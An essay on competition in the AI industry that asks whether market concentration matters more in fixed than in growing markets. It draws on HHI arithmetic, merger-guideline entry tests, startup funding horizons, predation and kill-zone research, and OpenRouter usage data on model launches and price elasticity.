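# Fixed and Growing Markets in the Case for Concern about AI Concentration

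## What it means for a market to be fixed or growing

Market concentration is the extent to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales. Governments have watched it for more than a century because a firm with few rivals can often charge more or offer less. In artificial intelligence, the worry centres on the developers of the most capable models, the companies that rent out the computers that run them, and the large technology platforms that own many of the routes to customers. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Corrigan (2025) argues that the industry is on course to become less competitive, with the platforms able to decide which startups reach the market. Other observers see rising sales and a stream of new firms, and conclude that there is little to fix.

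Part of this disagreement rests on an assumption, often left unstated by both sides, about whether the market is fixed or growing. In a fixed market, total sales do not grow over the period considered, so one firm's gain is another's loss. In a growing market, total sales rise, and a firm can gain sales without any rival losing them. An AI startup in a fixed market can therefore grow only by taking customers from incumbents, meaning firms already established in that market or in an adjacent one from which they can enter with an advantage. This raises the question of whether concentration matters more in a fixed market than in a growing one.

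### The case for "yes", and two replies

Suppose one incumbent has $80 million of a market's $100 million in yearly sales, and a new firm, or entrant, needs $30 million a year to survive. If the market is fixed at that size, the entrant must take at least $10 million from the incumbent, even if it wins every other firm's customers. The incumbent's customers would lose money, time or data by leaving, which economists call switching costs. The incumbent also sees each departure and has an immediate reason to respond with a lower price or a bundle the entrant cannot match. It does not need a clever strategy to keep its 80 per cent share if most customers stay where they are.

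If the market doubles, an incumbent that keeps every customer but wins no new ones sees its share fall from 80 to 40 per cent. The entrant can get its $30 million from the $100 million of new demand, much of it perhaps from buyers who have never chosen a supplier, without taking existing sales from anyone. Customer inertia can therefore protect a leader's share in a fixed market, but a leader in a growing market must also win some of the new demand to keep its share.

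Porter (2008) makes a similar argument in *The Five Competitive Forces That Shape Strategy*. Slow growth leads companies to fight for market share, while a growing market reduces rivalry because it gives every competitor opportunities. Porter writes for managers and is concerned with their profits, but a fight for share that lowers profits is usually good for customers, who pay less. A fixed market can therefore be hard on entrants but, for a while, good for buyers. The case for "yes" is strongest where incumbents have stopped competing with one another and compete only with newcomers.

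One reply is that customers also make choices during growth that they later find hard to undo. Some products have network effects, meaning that they become more valuable to each user as more people use them. AI may have a similar effect through data. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a loop that worries other scholars, in which more users supply more training data, the data improves the models, and better models attract more users. The paper itself rejects the conclusion that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. If the loop is strong, rapid growth speeds it up, and the market may tip towards one or a few firms, after which it is hard to reopen. *Antitrust & AI supply chains* reports that many competition officials privately admitted having missed or underrated such dynamics in the fast-growing digital markets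 that Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft came to dominate. These cases show that growth by itself does not keep a market open, though they don't show how often growing markets end up this way.

The other reply is that growth raises the stakes. If a tenth of what buyers pay is overcharge, a monopolist takes $10 million a year from them in a $100 million market and $100 million a year in a $1 billion market, not counting deadweight loss, the value lost on purchases that the high price prevents. Porter notes that fast growth can also put suppliers in a powerful position, and firms can compete hard for customers while all of them pay a monopolist for something they need.

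Lock-in affects how likely a lasting monopoly is, and the stakes affect how much harm it does once it exists. A growing market could therefore be less prone to monopoly than a fixed one and still harm buyers more on average.

### Four things that may be fixed

"Sales" normally means money, but at least four quantities can stop growing, and they do not have to stop together.

The number of buyers matters because a first-time buyer has no supplier to leave. Once every company that wants a customer-service chatbot has one, a supplier can win a new customer only if a company leaves another supplier and takes on the switching costs.

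Total spending in a market can keep rising after the number of buyers stops growing, if each buyer spends more. It can also stay fixed while the number of buyers grows. For example, if a hospital with a set technology budget buys an AI note-taker, it has to cut spending on something else, and the seller of that product loses what the AI firm gains.

Hours matter most for free products. A person who spends the evening with one chatbot or video feed is not spending it with another, and a higher income doesn't give them more hours in the evening. New users add to the total hours until there are no more to find.

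Finally, inputs are the things firms need for production, such as chips, electricity and skilled staff. Their supply may be fixed for only a year or two, until someone finishes a new factory or power station, but a startup with a year's cash could run out of money in that time.

A market can grow in money while staying fixed in quantity. Suppose, to use invented figures, that AI developers spend $10 billion on accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, in one year and $20 billion in the next, but factories can make only a million accelerators each year. The average price rises from $10,000 to $20,000. The chip seller's revenue doubles, but its customers are still competing for a fixed supply, so every additional accelerator that one developer secures is one that another goes without.

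What firms choose to sell also affects whether one firm's gain is another's loss. Porter calls competition zero-sum when rivals aim at the same needs of the same customers, and positive-sum when each serves a different group, which can enlarge the whole industry. His example is American casinos, which for decades competed hard by opening riverboats, resorts and family attractions, but rather little by lowering prices or raising payouts. The industry grew, but gambling did not get much cheaper for its customers.

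### Markets, shares and power

Whether a market is growing depends on how one defines it. Competition authorities define a relevant market as the products and geographic area within which buyers can readily switch between suppliers. They usually test a candidate group of products by asking whether a single firm that controlled them all would profit from a small but lasting price rise. If too many buyers would leave for something outside the group, the authorities widen it and repeat the test. An article in ProMarket explains that the US agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines extended the test to any comparable worsening of terms, which helps when products are free. Chatbots alone might form a growing market, but if people put the same questions to chatbots and search engines, the two together might form a market that grows slowly or not at all.

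A firm's market share is its sales divided by the total sales in the relevant market. To turn shares into a measure of concentration, authorities on both sides of the Atlantic use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, the sum of the squared shares. For three firms with 50, 30 and 20 per cent:

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 2.6. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE sulle concentrazioni fra imprese* (2026), a draft of new EU merger guidelines, sets the threshold at 2,000.

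The formula has no term for the size of the market, so three firms with these shares score 3,800 whether their combined sales are $1 million a year or $1 billion. How growth affects the index depends entirely on who gets the new sales, as doubling the market above shows.

| Who wins the new sales | Shares after the market doubles (%) | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| The three firms, in proportion | 50, 30, 20 | 3,800 |
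| Five entrants, equally | 25, 15, 10, and five firms with 10 each | 1,450 |
| The leader alone | 75, 15, 10 | 5,950 |

The middle row represents the intuitive argument, and the last row the fear of lock-in. In both, the market has doubled.

Concentration is easier to measure than market power, which is what people worry about. Market power is the ability to keep prices above, or quality below, the competitive level without losing too many customers. Concentration and market power often go together, but not always. The European Commission's draft points out that firms selling near-identical goods may compete vigorously even in a concentrated market, and that firms whose customers cannot easily leave may raise prices even in a market that is not especially concentrated. A high concentration index can also mean that efficient firms have won customers by being better. A firm with low profits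 may still have market power and be holding prices down for now to build scale. This possibility is important in a young industry where firms lose money on purpose.

Economists judge the resulting harm by one of two standards. Consumer welfare is what buyers gain, measured as the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. Total welfare adds the sellers' profits. Suppose a subscription costs $5 to supply and a customer values it at $30. At a price of $10, the customer gains $20 and the firm $5. At $20, the customer gains $10 and the firm $15, so consumer welfare halves but total welfare stays at $25. Total welfare falls only if the higher price drives away some customers who value the service at more than $5. Someone who judges by total welfare alone will therefore object less to a large, profitable AI monopoly than someone who judges by consumer welfare. Neither standard covers every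 concern. One example, from Corrigan's brief, is the risk to national resilience if the whole country depends on a few developers with the same blind spots.

### The layers of the AI industry

"The AI market" consists of several layers, each a market of its own. Model developers need computing power, which comes from chips, and most rent it from cloud companies. The same firms or others then turn the models into applications. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated an HHI for many of these layers and found that concentration rises steeply from the user back towards the raw materials.

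The chip layer is the most concentrated. One company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives that market a concentration index of 10,000. One firm does close to 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that joins an accelerator's parts together (8,100), and three firms supply nearly all of the fast memory (4,174). Further up the supply chain, gallium production scores about 9,800, but that figure counts a country as a single firm, so it measures exposure to a government more than market power in the usual sense.

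Akimitsu calculates a concentration score of 1,410 for cloud computing, below the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. Corrigan calls the same layer highly concentrated because Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of it. He cites shares of 31, 24 and 11 per cent from early 2024. The squares of those shares add up to 1,658, so even on his numbers the three companies alone do not put the layer above 1,800. Akimitsu and Corrigan disagree mostly about what counts as "concentrated".

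In the model layer, firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train large general-purpose systems. Akimitsu puts the index for use of the leading models near 1,150, with about a dozen providers. An index based on revenue could look different if some providers' customers pay far more than others'. The last layer is applications, such as ChatGPT or a legal-research tool that a startup builds on a model it pays OpenAI to use. Many applications reach their users through app stores, phones and office software that the large technology companies control.

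Akimitsu concludes that people in the public debate are looking for concentration in the wrong place. That may well be right for any single layer, but an index calculated one layer at a time does not measure a firm's presence across all of them. Google designs chips, rents out computing, trains models, sells applications and owns the Android phone system with its app store. It is one of several cloud companies and one of a dozen model developers, and neither layer's index reflects that it sells computing to developers it competes with. Anthropic, by contrast, largely depends on other firms for computing and distribution, as Corrigan points out, and those firms have leverage over it.

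Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple are the platform incumbents. Each came to AI with an established business in a related market and some mix of customers, data, computing power and cash that a startup has to buy or do without. OpenAI is harder to label. It was an entrant in late 2022, when ChatGPT attracted an enormous number of users without taking them from any incumbent. Serving them took more computing than OpenAI could pay for. In January 2023 it accepted $10 billion in cash and cloud credits from Microsoft, made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider and promised it a large share of future profits. OpenAI is now an incumbent to any startup with its own chatbot.

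## How much an entrant must win, and how long it has

Growth helps an entrant only if enough new demand arrives before its money runs out. How much is enough depends on the entrant's minimum viable scale, the smallest yearly sales at which it can cover its costs, and on its horizon, the time it has to reach that scale. Call the scale m and the horizon T, in years. If a market has yearly sales of S today and grows at a rate g, its yearly sales after T years are S(1 + g)ᵀ, and the new demand is whatever that adds to S. An entrant that takes nothing from incumbents must therefore win this share of the new demand:

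m / (S[(1 + g)ᵀ − 1])

Suppose a market has sales of $100 million a year, and an entrant needs to reach $10 million a year within two years. If the market is fixed, the entrant must take the whole $10 million from incumbents. If the market grows 5 per cent a year, it adds $10.25 million in two years, and the entrant must win 98 per cent of the new sales to avoid taking any from incumbents. If it grows 50 per cent a year, it adds $125 million, and the entrant needs only 8 per cent of the new sales.

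| Yearly growth | Share of new demand needed within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No new demand | No new demand |
| 5% | 98% | 36% |
| 20% | 23% | 7% |
| 50% | 8% | 1.5% |

A slow-growing market is therefore close to a fixed one for an entrant with little time, but much less so for one that can wait. Five years of growth at 5 per cent create as much new demand as two years at 13 per cent. But waiting creates no new demand in a market that does not grow, and an entrant below its viable scale loses money every year it waits.

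Entrants can reach some demand even in a fixed market, because contracts expire and some customers then consider other suppliers. If customers who account for a fifth of the $100 million are open to switching within two years, the entrant needs to win half of that $20 million. That is about the same share as it would need of the new demand in a market growing at 10 per cent. Short contracts and low switching costs can therefore partly substitute for growth.

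### The same sum in merger law

Competition authorities make a similar judgement when two firms in a concentrated market want to merge. The firms often argue that if they raised prices afterwards, new rivals would enter and bring prices back down. The Department of Justice's *1992 Merger Guidelines* give the fullest method for testing that argument. They also set out the policy of the other US antitrust agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Both agencies accepted the argument only if entry would be timely, likely and sufficient.

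Entry was "likely" if it would be profitable at pre-merger prices. The agencies chose those prices because entry strong enough to undo a price rise would bring prices back to that level, so an entrant that could survive only at the higher price would not solve the problem. They defined minimum viable scale as the smallest average yearly sales that would keep the entrant profitable at pre-merger prices. If those sales were more than the entrant could hope to win, they treated entry as unlikely.

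To estimate the sales open to an entrant, the agencies started with the sales a merged firm loses when it raises its price, which they typically put at 5 per cent of the market's sales. They added the entrant's share of expected growth in demand, any sales it could securely take from incumbents, for example by signing up customers in advance, and any further sales that incumbents would give up in response to entry. They subtracted sales that incumbents had tied up through long contracts or by owning their customers, and sales that incumbents could win back with spare capacity. They counted growth only if they expected a long-lasting change in demand, over at least the two years after the harm began.

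In the $100 million market, the merger would open up $5 million of sales. If the market is fixed, that is half of what the entrant needs, and it must win the rest from customers who already have a supplier. If the market grows 5 per cent a year, an entrant that could expect half of the $10.25 million in new demand would have just over $10 million in all, which is just enough. The same merger could therefore be harmful in a fixed market but fairly harmless in a growing one.

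To be "timely", entry generally had to go from first planning to a significant effect on the market within two years. That period had to cover design, permits, construction, marketing and customer testing. To be "sufficient", entry had to be large enough, and the entrants' products similar enough to those of the merging firms. The agencies would not accept entry as sufficient if incumbents controlled the assets that entrants needed, even if demand was high. An AI developer that could not get chips would therefore fail this test, however fast its market was growing.

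American guidance has since dropped the explicit calculation. The Department of Justice's *1997 Merger Guidelines* kept the three conditions. The 2010 revision removed both the minimum-viable-scale calculation and the fixed two-year limit. The agencies called its treatment of entry a "simplified discussion" in an announcement reproduced in teaching materials by Applied Antitrust (2024). The 2023 guidelines are stricter in tone. Entry must come fast enough to replace the lost competition before the loss has any effect, and the agencies note that entry takes significant time in most industries. They also ask why a merger would bring in a firm that had no plans to enter before. The 2023 passage on entry has no formula and no separate allowance for growing demand. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told his staff in February 2025 that these guidelines remained in effect.

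The European Commission made the link to growth more directly in its 2004 guidelines on mergers between competitors. Officials consider how the market is expected to develop, on the reasoning that entry is more likely to be profitable where they expect high growth than where the market is mature or shrinking. In the same passage, the Commission warns that economies of scale or network effects may make entry unprofitable unless the entrant can win a large share. The overall test, as summarized on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, is again whether entry is likely, timely and sufficient, and "timely" normally means within two years.

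The Commission has adopted new guidelines, which will replace those for mergers notified after 1 January 2027, according to *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (EUbusiness, 2026). In the April 2026 draft, the Commission kept the three conditions and the normal period of two years, but allowed longer periods where the market, the kind of harm or the abilities of future entrants justify them, such as when an entrant has already started building at the time of the investigation. The draft's paragraphs on entry do not repeat the 2004 sentence about high growth, although the Commission took account of fast growth when interpreting market shares elsewhere in the draft. The paragraphs on entry put more weight on evidence about particular firms. Before accepting that a rival would offset the loss of an existing competitor, the Commission would typically want to see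 that the rival has concrete plans to enter or expand on the relevant scale.

In its response to the draft, ERT (2026), a lobby group of leading European industrial companies, argued that the two-year norm "lacks a clear basis". It reasoned that if the Commission may look many years ahead for harm, it should look equally far ahead for entry. That is fair where the harm would arise late, and the draft already allows for such cases. It is less persuasive where prices would rise at once. If a merged firm overcharges buyers by $10 million a year, they will have lost $50 million by the time a rival arrives after five years.

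The authority's horizon is how long buyers should have to wait for relief, while the entrant's is how long it can survive without a profit. A startup with enough money for six years may be a real future competitor but still arrive too late to justify a merger today, while one with enough for only a year may never get far enough for the authority to count it.

### What sets a startup's horizon

Cash is the first limit on how long an entrant has. A startup's runway is the money it has in the bank divided by the amount it loses each month. A startup with $48 million that loses $2 million a month has 24 months, but raising more money takes time, so it may have only 18 months to produce results that will convince investors. That difference matters a good deal to the entrant in the $100 million market, because at 5 per cent growth the market adds only $7.6 million in 18 months, which is less than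 the entrant needs even if it wins all of it. At 50 per cent growth the market adds $84 million, and the entrant needs to win 12 per cent of that.

Investors' timetables also limit how long an entrant has. A venture capital fund usually holds money from pension funds, universities and rich individuals for about ten years, often with an option to extend by a year or two. It makes most of its first investments in the early years and then has to return cash, which it can do only if its companies list on the stock market or someone buys its stakes. If a ten-year fund first invests in a startup in the fund's fourth year, the startup has about six years before its backers begin to press for a sale. It can bring in newer investors with more time, but only if what it has achieved so far persuades them.

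Growth adds new demand and also tends to lengthen an entrant's horizon, because investors will fund several more years of losses if sales are rising fast. In a fixed market, a young firm's sales usually rise more slowly, so its investors have less reason to continue. T and g are separate in the formula, but in practice a low g often leads to a low T.

The leading AI developers show how long investors will fund companies that lose money. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing the two companies' financial documents, that Anthropic expected to break even in 2028, while OpenAI expected an operating loss of about $74 billion that year and a profit in 2030. On those forecasts, OpenAI would go about eight years from the launch of ChatGPT without a profit. Investors kept funding both companies. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a funding round of $30 billion, and OpenAI announced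 one of $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing or chips that OpenAI needs, so how long OpenAI can operate at a loss depends partly on incumbents' willingness to fund it.

Few other entrants have had such patience, and some left early. Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, largely to license its technology. Google made a similar arrangement that August with Character.AI, another chatbot startup, for a reported $2.7 billion. Both startups had won users in a market that was growing extremely fast, but Inflection still had no business that could pay for its next models. This suggests that gaining users does little for an entrant if its revenue grows too late.

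### Cutting the horizon short

An incumbent with a lot of cash may try to make the entrant run out of money sooner. The economist Lester Telser set out this "long purse" argument in the 1960s. The richer firm sells at a loss, the poorer firm has to match it, and the poorer firm goes bankrupt first. One objection is that if the entrant would be profitable after the price war, investors should lend it enough to last. An incumbent that expects them to do so should not start the war.

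Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein answered the objection in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (1990). They begin with an investor who often cannot prove how much a young firm has earned, which may tempt its founder to hide profits. The investor's main protection is the threat to refuse further money after a bad result. This threat discourages founders from hiding profits, but it also gives a rival a reason to cause bad results.

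In a hypothetical example, a startup needs $10 million to operate in each of two periods, and in each it earns either $8 million or $24 million, with equal chances. It earns $16 million per period on average, so the business is worth running. But in the second period the founder will always report the lower figure, because the investor has no threat left to make. The investor would get back only $8 million of its $10 million, so nobody would fund that period by itself.

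With two periods, the investor can offer the second $10 million only if the founder pays $16 million after the first period. A founder who earned $24 million will pay, because reporting the lower figure would save $8 million now but lose the second period, which is worth $8 million to the founder on average. The investor then loses $2 million if the first period goes badly and gains $4 million over both periods if it goes well. The average gain is $1 million, so the investor funds the startup.

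Now suppose the incumbent cuts its price in the first period and raises the chance of a bad result from one half to three quarters. The investor's average gain of $1 million becomes a loss of $0.5 million. An investor who expects this will not fund the startup, even though the business is sound. If the investor has already invested, the price war raises the startup's chance of losing its funding by 25 percentage points. If the incumbent expects to earn $40 million alone and $20 million with a rival, that increase is worth $5 million to it, so it profits from any price war that costs less.

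In the model, investors can make a price war less useful by promising to keep funding the entrant after a bad result. But that promise also weakens the founder's reason to report profits honestly, so even an entrant with a good product cannot count on unlimited patience from its investors.

Growth has mixed effects on this strategy, though this argument goes beyond the 1990 paper. An incumbent that expects the market to become much larger gains more by removing a rival now, and its discounts apply to today's smaller sales. This makes predation tempting in the years just before rapid growth. But when many new buyers are arriving, the incumbent has to win over more of them to make the entrant's results look bad, whereas in a fixed market it can aim its discounts at the few customers who are thinking of leaving.

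Low prices are weak evidence of predation in AI, since nearly every company has sold at a loss at some point to gain users. Bolton and Scharfstein showed that predation can be rational, and that it works best against firms whose investors judge them on short-term results. A startup with 18 months of cash, selling one application that a platform can add to its office software at no extra charge, is a much better target than a developer with $30 billion of new funding.

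### Being bought by the incumbent

A startup does not have to reach viable scale if another company buys it first. Many investors plan mainly on a sale to a large technology company. The prospect of a sale can encourage entry, because it lets investors profit from a firm that could never have survived alone. Such sales also mean that many entrants end up strengthening the incumbent.

Some venture capitalists describe a "kill zone" around the large platforms, an area of business so close to theirs that startups in it are not worth funding. In *Kill Zone* (2020), Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales offered an explanation that works even if the platform pays high prices for startups. Suppose a new social network is better than the existing one. The first people to switch have to learn how to use it and leave their contacts behind. If they expect the incumbent to buy the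 newcomer soon and copy its best features into the old network, they are better off waiting. The newcomer then attracts fewer early users and is worth less as an independent firm, so the incumbent can buy it for less. Investors anticipate the lower price and put in less money.

Their evidence is that after Google or Facebook bought a startup in a large deal, venture investment in similar startups fell over the next three years, compared with investment in other software startups. Critics have pointed out that this is a small number of deals by two companies. The fall could also have another explanation: big acquisitions tend to come when a field is fashionable, and funding would have dropped back afterwards anyway. Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer (2022), in *Big Tech platform acquisitions of start-ups and venture capital funding for innovation*, studied a much larger set of acquisitions and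 found that venture funding in the same line of business rose afterwards, although the rise soon faded.

The two findings may both be right. Investors learn from an ordinary purchase that buyers exist, while customers may take a very large one as a sign that the independent alternative is about to disappear. The mechanism in *Kill Zone* also needs switching costs and network effects, so it should be strongest in a mature market where most users already use the incumbent's product. First-time users have no old network to stay in while they wait, so a growing market does seem safer in this respect, at least until those users have settled on a product.

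The new EU merger guidelines reflect both sides of the debate. They include the Commission's first guidance on killer acquisitions, which The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and market power threats* (2026) describes as takeovers in which the buyer may want to shut down a product that a rival is still developing. They also create an "Innovation Shield" for unproblematic deals involving research projects and innovative startups. EUbusiness reports that the shield is meant to reassure companies and their investors. If authorities blocked every such sale, investors would lose one way of getting their money back, and some startups would have less time to succeed or get no funding at all.

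### When growth does not reach the entrant

The formula gives the share of new demand that an entrant needs, but not whether it can win that share when incumbents want the same customers. In a footnote to the 1992 guidelines, the Department of Justice said that an entrant's share of growth depends on whether incumbents are short of capacity or have already committed to expand, and on how new buyers would view each firm's product and reputation. An incumbent with spare capacity, a trusted name and a product already on the customer's computer may take most of the growth.

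Suppose incumbents win 80 per cent of the new demand in the $100 million market. The market must then add $50 million before the remaining fifth of new demand can support one entrant. That takes about eight years at 5 per cent growth, a little over two years at 20 per cent, and one year at 50 per cent. If two entrants share that fifth equally, the market has to double, which takes 14 years at 5 per cent and nearly four at 20 per cent. Moderate growth does little to help entrants against strong incumbents, but very fast growth can still make room for them.

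The market for workplace messaging grew quickly, and an incumbent won much of the growth. Slack, a startup, had more than 10 million daily users in early 2019. Microsoft had launched a rival, Teams, in 2017 and included it in its Office subscriptions at no extra charge. Microsoft reported 13 million daily Teams users in July 2019 and 75 million in April 2020, after the pandemic had sent office workers home. Slack kept growing too, and in December 2020 Salesforce, a large software company, agreed to buy it for $27.7 billion. Growth made Slack valuable, but Microsoft still overtook it with customers who already paid for Office. Incumbents may also build capacity or buy up scarce inputs before the demand arrives.

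The other weak point is that the formula holds minimum viable scale constant. As a market grows, customers may come to expect better products, more features and round-the-clock support, and the sales that would once have kept a firm alive are no longer enough. If the entrant's minimum scale rises at the same rate as the market, the sums look different:

| Growth and horizon | Share needed if minimum scale stays at $10 million | Share needed if it grows with the market |
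|---|---|---|
| 5%, 2 years | 98% | 108% |
| 5%, 5 years | 36% | 46% |
| 50%, 2 years | 8% | 18% |
| 50%, 5 years | 1.5% | 12% |

At 5 per cent growth over two years, the entrant would now need more than all the new demand, so it would have to take some sales from incumbents. Faster growth reduces the share of new demand it needs, but never below 10 per cent, the ratio of minimum scale to market size at the start. A market like this has room for only a few firms, whether its sales are $100 million or $10 billion.

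If minimum scale rises faster than the market, having more time can make entry harder. If sales grow by 50 per cent a year while the minimum scale doubles every year, an entrant with one year needs 40 per cent of the new demand. It needs 32 per cent with two years, 34 per cent with three and 49 per cent with five. A second year helps because the market has had time to grow, but each additional year after that makes entry harder.

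The Department of Justice's 1992 guidelines list conditions that make minimum viable scale large, including high fixed costs, especially sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves, and long delays before customers accept the product. Training a frontier AI model involves a large sunk cost, and hospitals, banks and governments can take years to approve a new supplier. High growth in AI sales helps a developer of such models only if sales grow faster than the cost of staying competitive. A startup that builds an application on someone else's model avoids most of the training cost, so the same growth may leave it much more room to enter.

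## Whether AI products enlarge markets or take sales from rivals

A new product can create some of the growth its maker needs by making sales that no existing product would have made. Economists call this market expansion, and they call sales taken from existing products business stealing. A translator who pays for an AI tool for the first time expands the market, while one who cancels another subscription to pay for it does not.

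The diversion ratio is the usual measure of how far a product takes sales from rivals rather than enlarging the market. If one chatbot raises its price and loses 100 customers, 60 of whom move to a particular rival, the diversion ratio to that rival is 60 per cent. For a new product, the ratio is the sales that existing products lose because of the launch, divided by the new product's sales. A ratio of zero means every sale is new to the market, and a ratio of 100 per cent means every sale comes from a rival.

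It is hard to know what rivals would have sold without the launch. Suppose the existing firms sell $100 million this year and would have sold $130 million next year, but an entrant sells $40 million and they sell only $115 million. Their sales rose, so a simple before-and-after comparison shows no business stealing. But they lost $15 million in sales to the entrant, so the diversion ratio, the share of the entrant's sales taken from existing firms, is 15/40, or 37.5 per cent. In a fixed market, the same loss would immediately appear as a fall in sales. Growth can therefore hide business stealing from economists, and perhaps from the existing firms, which may then respond more slowly.

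### What happened when new models arrived

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on AI models. It covers access through an API, a connection that lets a company's software send text to a model. The company pays by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word. The main data are daily usage figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. The researchers checked many of the results against records of individual firms' usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft, and a third holds posts at Amazon and a university.

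Neither dataset covers people who use chatbots such as ChatGPT directly. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies and app developers, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent usage. Azure's customers are probably more established, but nearly all the widely used models on Azure in that period were OpenAI's.

Entry was rapid in 2025. During the year, the number of models that had ever appeared on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651, the number of developers from 43 to 85, and the number of inference providers, companies that run models for customers, from 27 to 90. Almost all of this growth came from open models, which anyone can download and run. By December, 75 of the 85 developers were making open models, and the number making closed ones had stayed at ten since April. These figures suggest that 2025 was a good year to enter with an open model or rented computers but a poor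 one to start a closed-model company, though they are cumulative counts and so leave out exits.

The leaders also changed often. Anthropic had about half of OpenRouter's usage at its peak in early 2025, Google had just over 40 per cent by the middle of the year, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gained a large share from late August. The ten most popular models in December had about 60 per cent of all usage, up from about 30 per cent in September, and none of them had existed in February. Open models rose from a quarter of usage in January to 45 per cent in August, then fell to a quarter by December.

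However, concentration did not fall. The leading developer at any time had between 25 and 50 per cent of usage. The concentration index was between 3,000 and 5,000 within programming, health and marketing, and close to 8,000 within translation, though Demirer and colleagues warn that these categories are not markets in the antitrust sense. Still, a developer could lose the lead within months on this platform, as one would expect where customers can switch by changing a line of code. This is weaker evidence about customers who have built a model into their office software.

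Demirer and colleagues tracked the usage of popular models for 20 days before and after several launches to see whose sales a new model takes. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell almost one for one as the new model's usage rose. Usage of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Claude 4 Sonnet later took usage from Claude 3.7 in the same way, although many customers stayed with the older model. On Azure, the share of firms using the two most popular existing models fell steeply after GPT-4o launched in May 2024. In these cases, the new model seems to have taken most of its sales from the developer's own older models.

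By contrast, no popular rival lost usage when Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, launched, and total usage on OpenRouter rose along with the new model's. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed much the same pattern. The effect of Gemini 2.5 Pro is less clear, because usage of Claude 3.7 and a DeepSeek model levelled off as usage of Gemini 2.5 Pro grew, but without a sudden break at the launch. In the most striking case, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a huge share within a week in August 2025. Usage of Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the leading coding model at the time, stayed on its earlier trend, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that Grok enlarged the market.

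In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) had already examined three of these launches in April 2025, using three months of OpenRouter data. He too found that Claude 3.7 took usage from Claude 3.5, while the Gemini models seemed to bring in new demand. He presented this as some of the first evidence on diversion ratios for AI models, but the paper shows usage graphs and doesn't estimate the ratios.

"Expansion" may be too strong a word here. Total usage was already climbing steeply, so a rival that stayed on its trend may still have lost growth it would otherwise have had. Demirer and colleagues also found that launches other than Grok's did not noticeably lift total usage above its trend, which is evidence against very large expansion effects. And a customer who is new to OpenRouter may not be new to AI. If a company stops buying directly from Anthropic and tries Grok through OpenRouter, the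 data show an additional customer, even though Anthropic has lost one. Fradkin had to assume that launches do not move people on or off the platform.

xAI subsidised Grok Code Fast 1 heavily, and the coding app Roo Code offered it for free, so some of the new usage was probably work that nobody would have paid for. The launch shows that a well-funded firm can grow extremely fast without visibly hurting the leader, but not that a startup could do so while charging enough to cover its costs.

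An entrant can also win customers who keep using their old supplier, a practice economists call multihoming. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to nearly half in mid-2025. But most of these firms gave more than 90 per cent of their usage to a single model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. Fradkin found a more even mix inside popular apps such as Roo Code, but each of an app's many users may be loyal to one model. Multihoming therefore makes it easier for an entrant to get a trial but doesn't bring it much revenue at first.

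### What cheaper AI does to total spending

New models have also made AI much cheaper. According to Demirer and colleagues, the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Whether lower prices make a market larger in money depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is a constant e and the price changes by a factor r, total spending changes by a factor of r¹⁻ᵉ. Halving the price then has these effects:

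| Elasticity | Use | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 times as high | Falls by about a quarter |
| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged |
| 1.11 | 2.2 times as high | Rises by 8% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as high | Rises by 41% |

Lower prices alone therefore increase total spending on AI only when the price elasticity of demand is above 1. People in the industry often call this effect the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

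Estimating the elasticity is difficult because better models usually cost more and sell more, so a simple comparison makes buyers look indifferent to price. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing inference providers that sell the same open model at different prices. Their two main estimates are 1.08 and 1.11, and the statistical uncertainty around the second runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5. Some of the measured response is automatic, because OpenRouter's software sometimes picks the provider, partly on price.

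Even if the elasticity of 1.11 is exactly right, it describes demand for one provider's offer, including sales taken from other providers. Suppose a provider cuts its price by 10 per cent and sells 11 per cent more, with 6 of those 11 points coming from rivals. If all providers made the same cut, none would gain sales from the others. Sales would rise by only 5 per cent, so the market's own elasticity would be about 0.5.

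For providers of similar size and kind, the market's elasticity generally equals a single provider's elasticity multiplied by one minus the diversion ratio, which is the share of a provider's extra sales taken from rivals. With a single-provider elasticity estimated at 1.11, the market's elasticity falls below 1 once that share exceeds about a tenth. These providers sell the same model, so the true share is probably far higher. Demirer and colleagues also conclude that their results are evidence against a Jevons effect in the short run.

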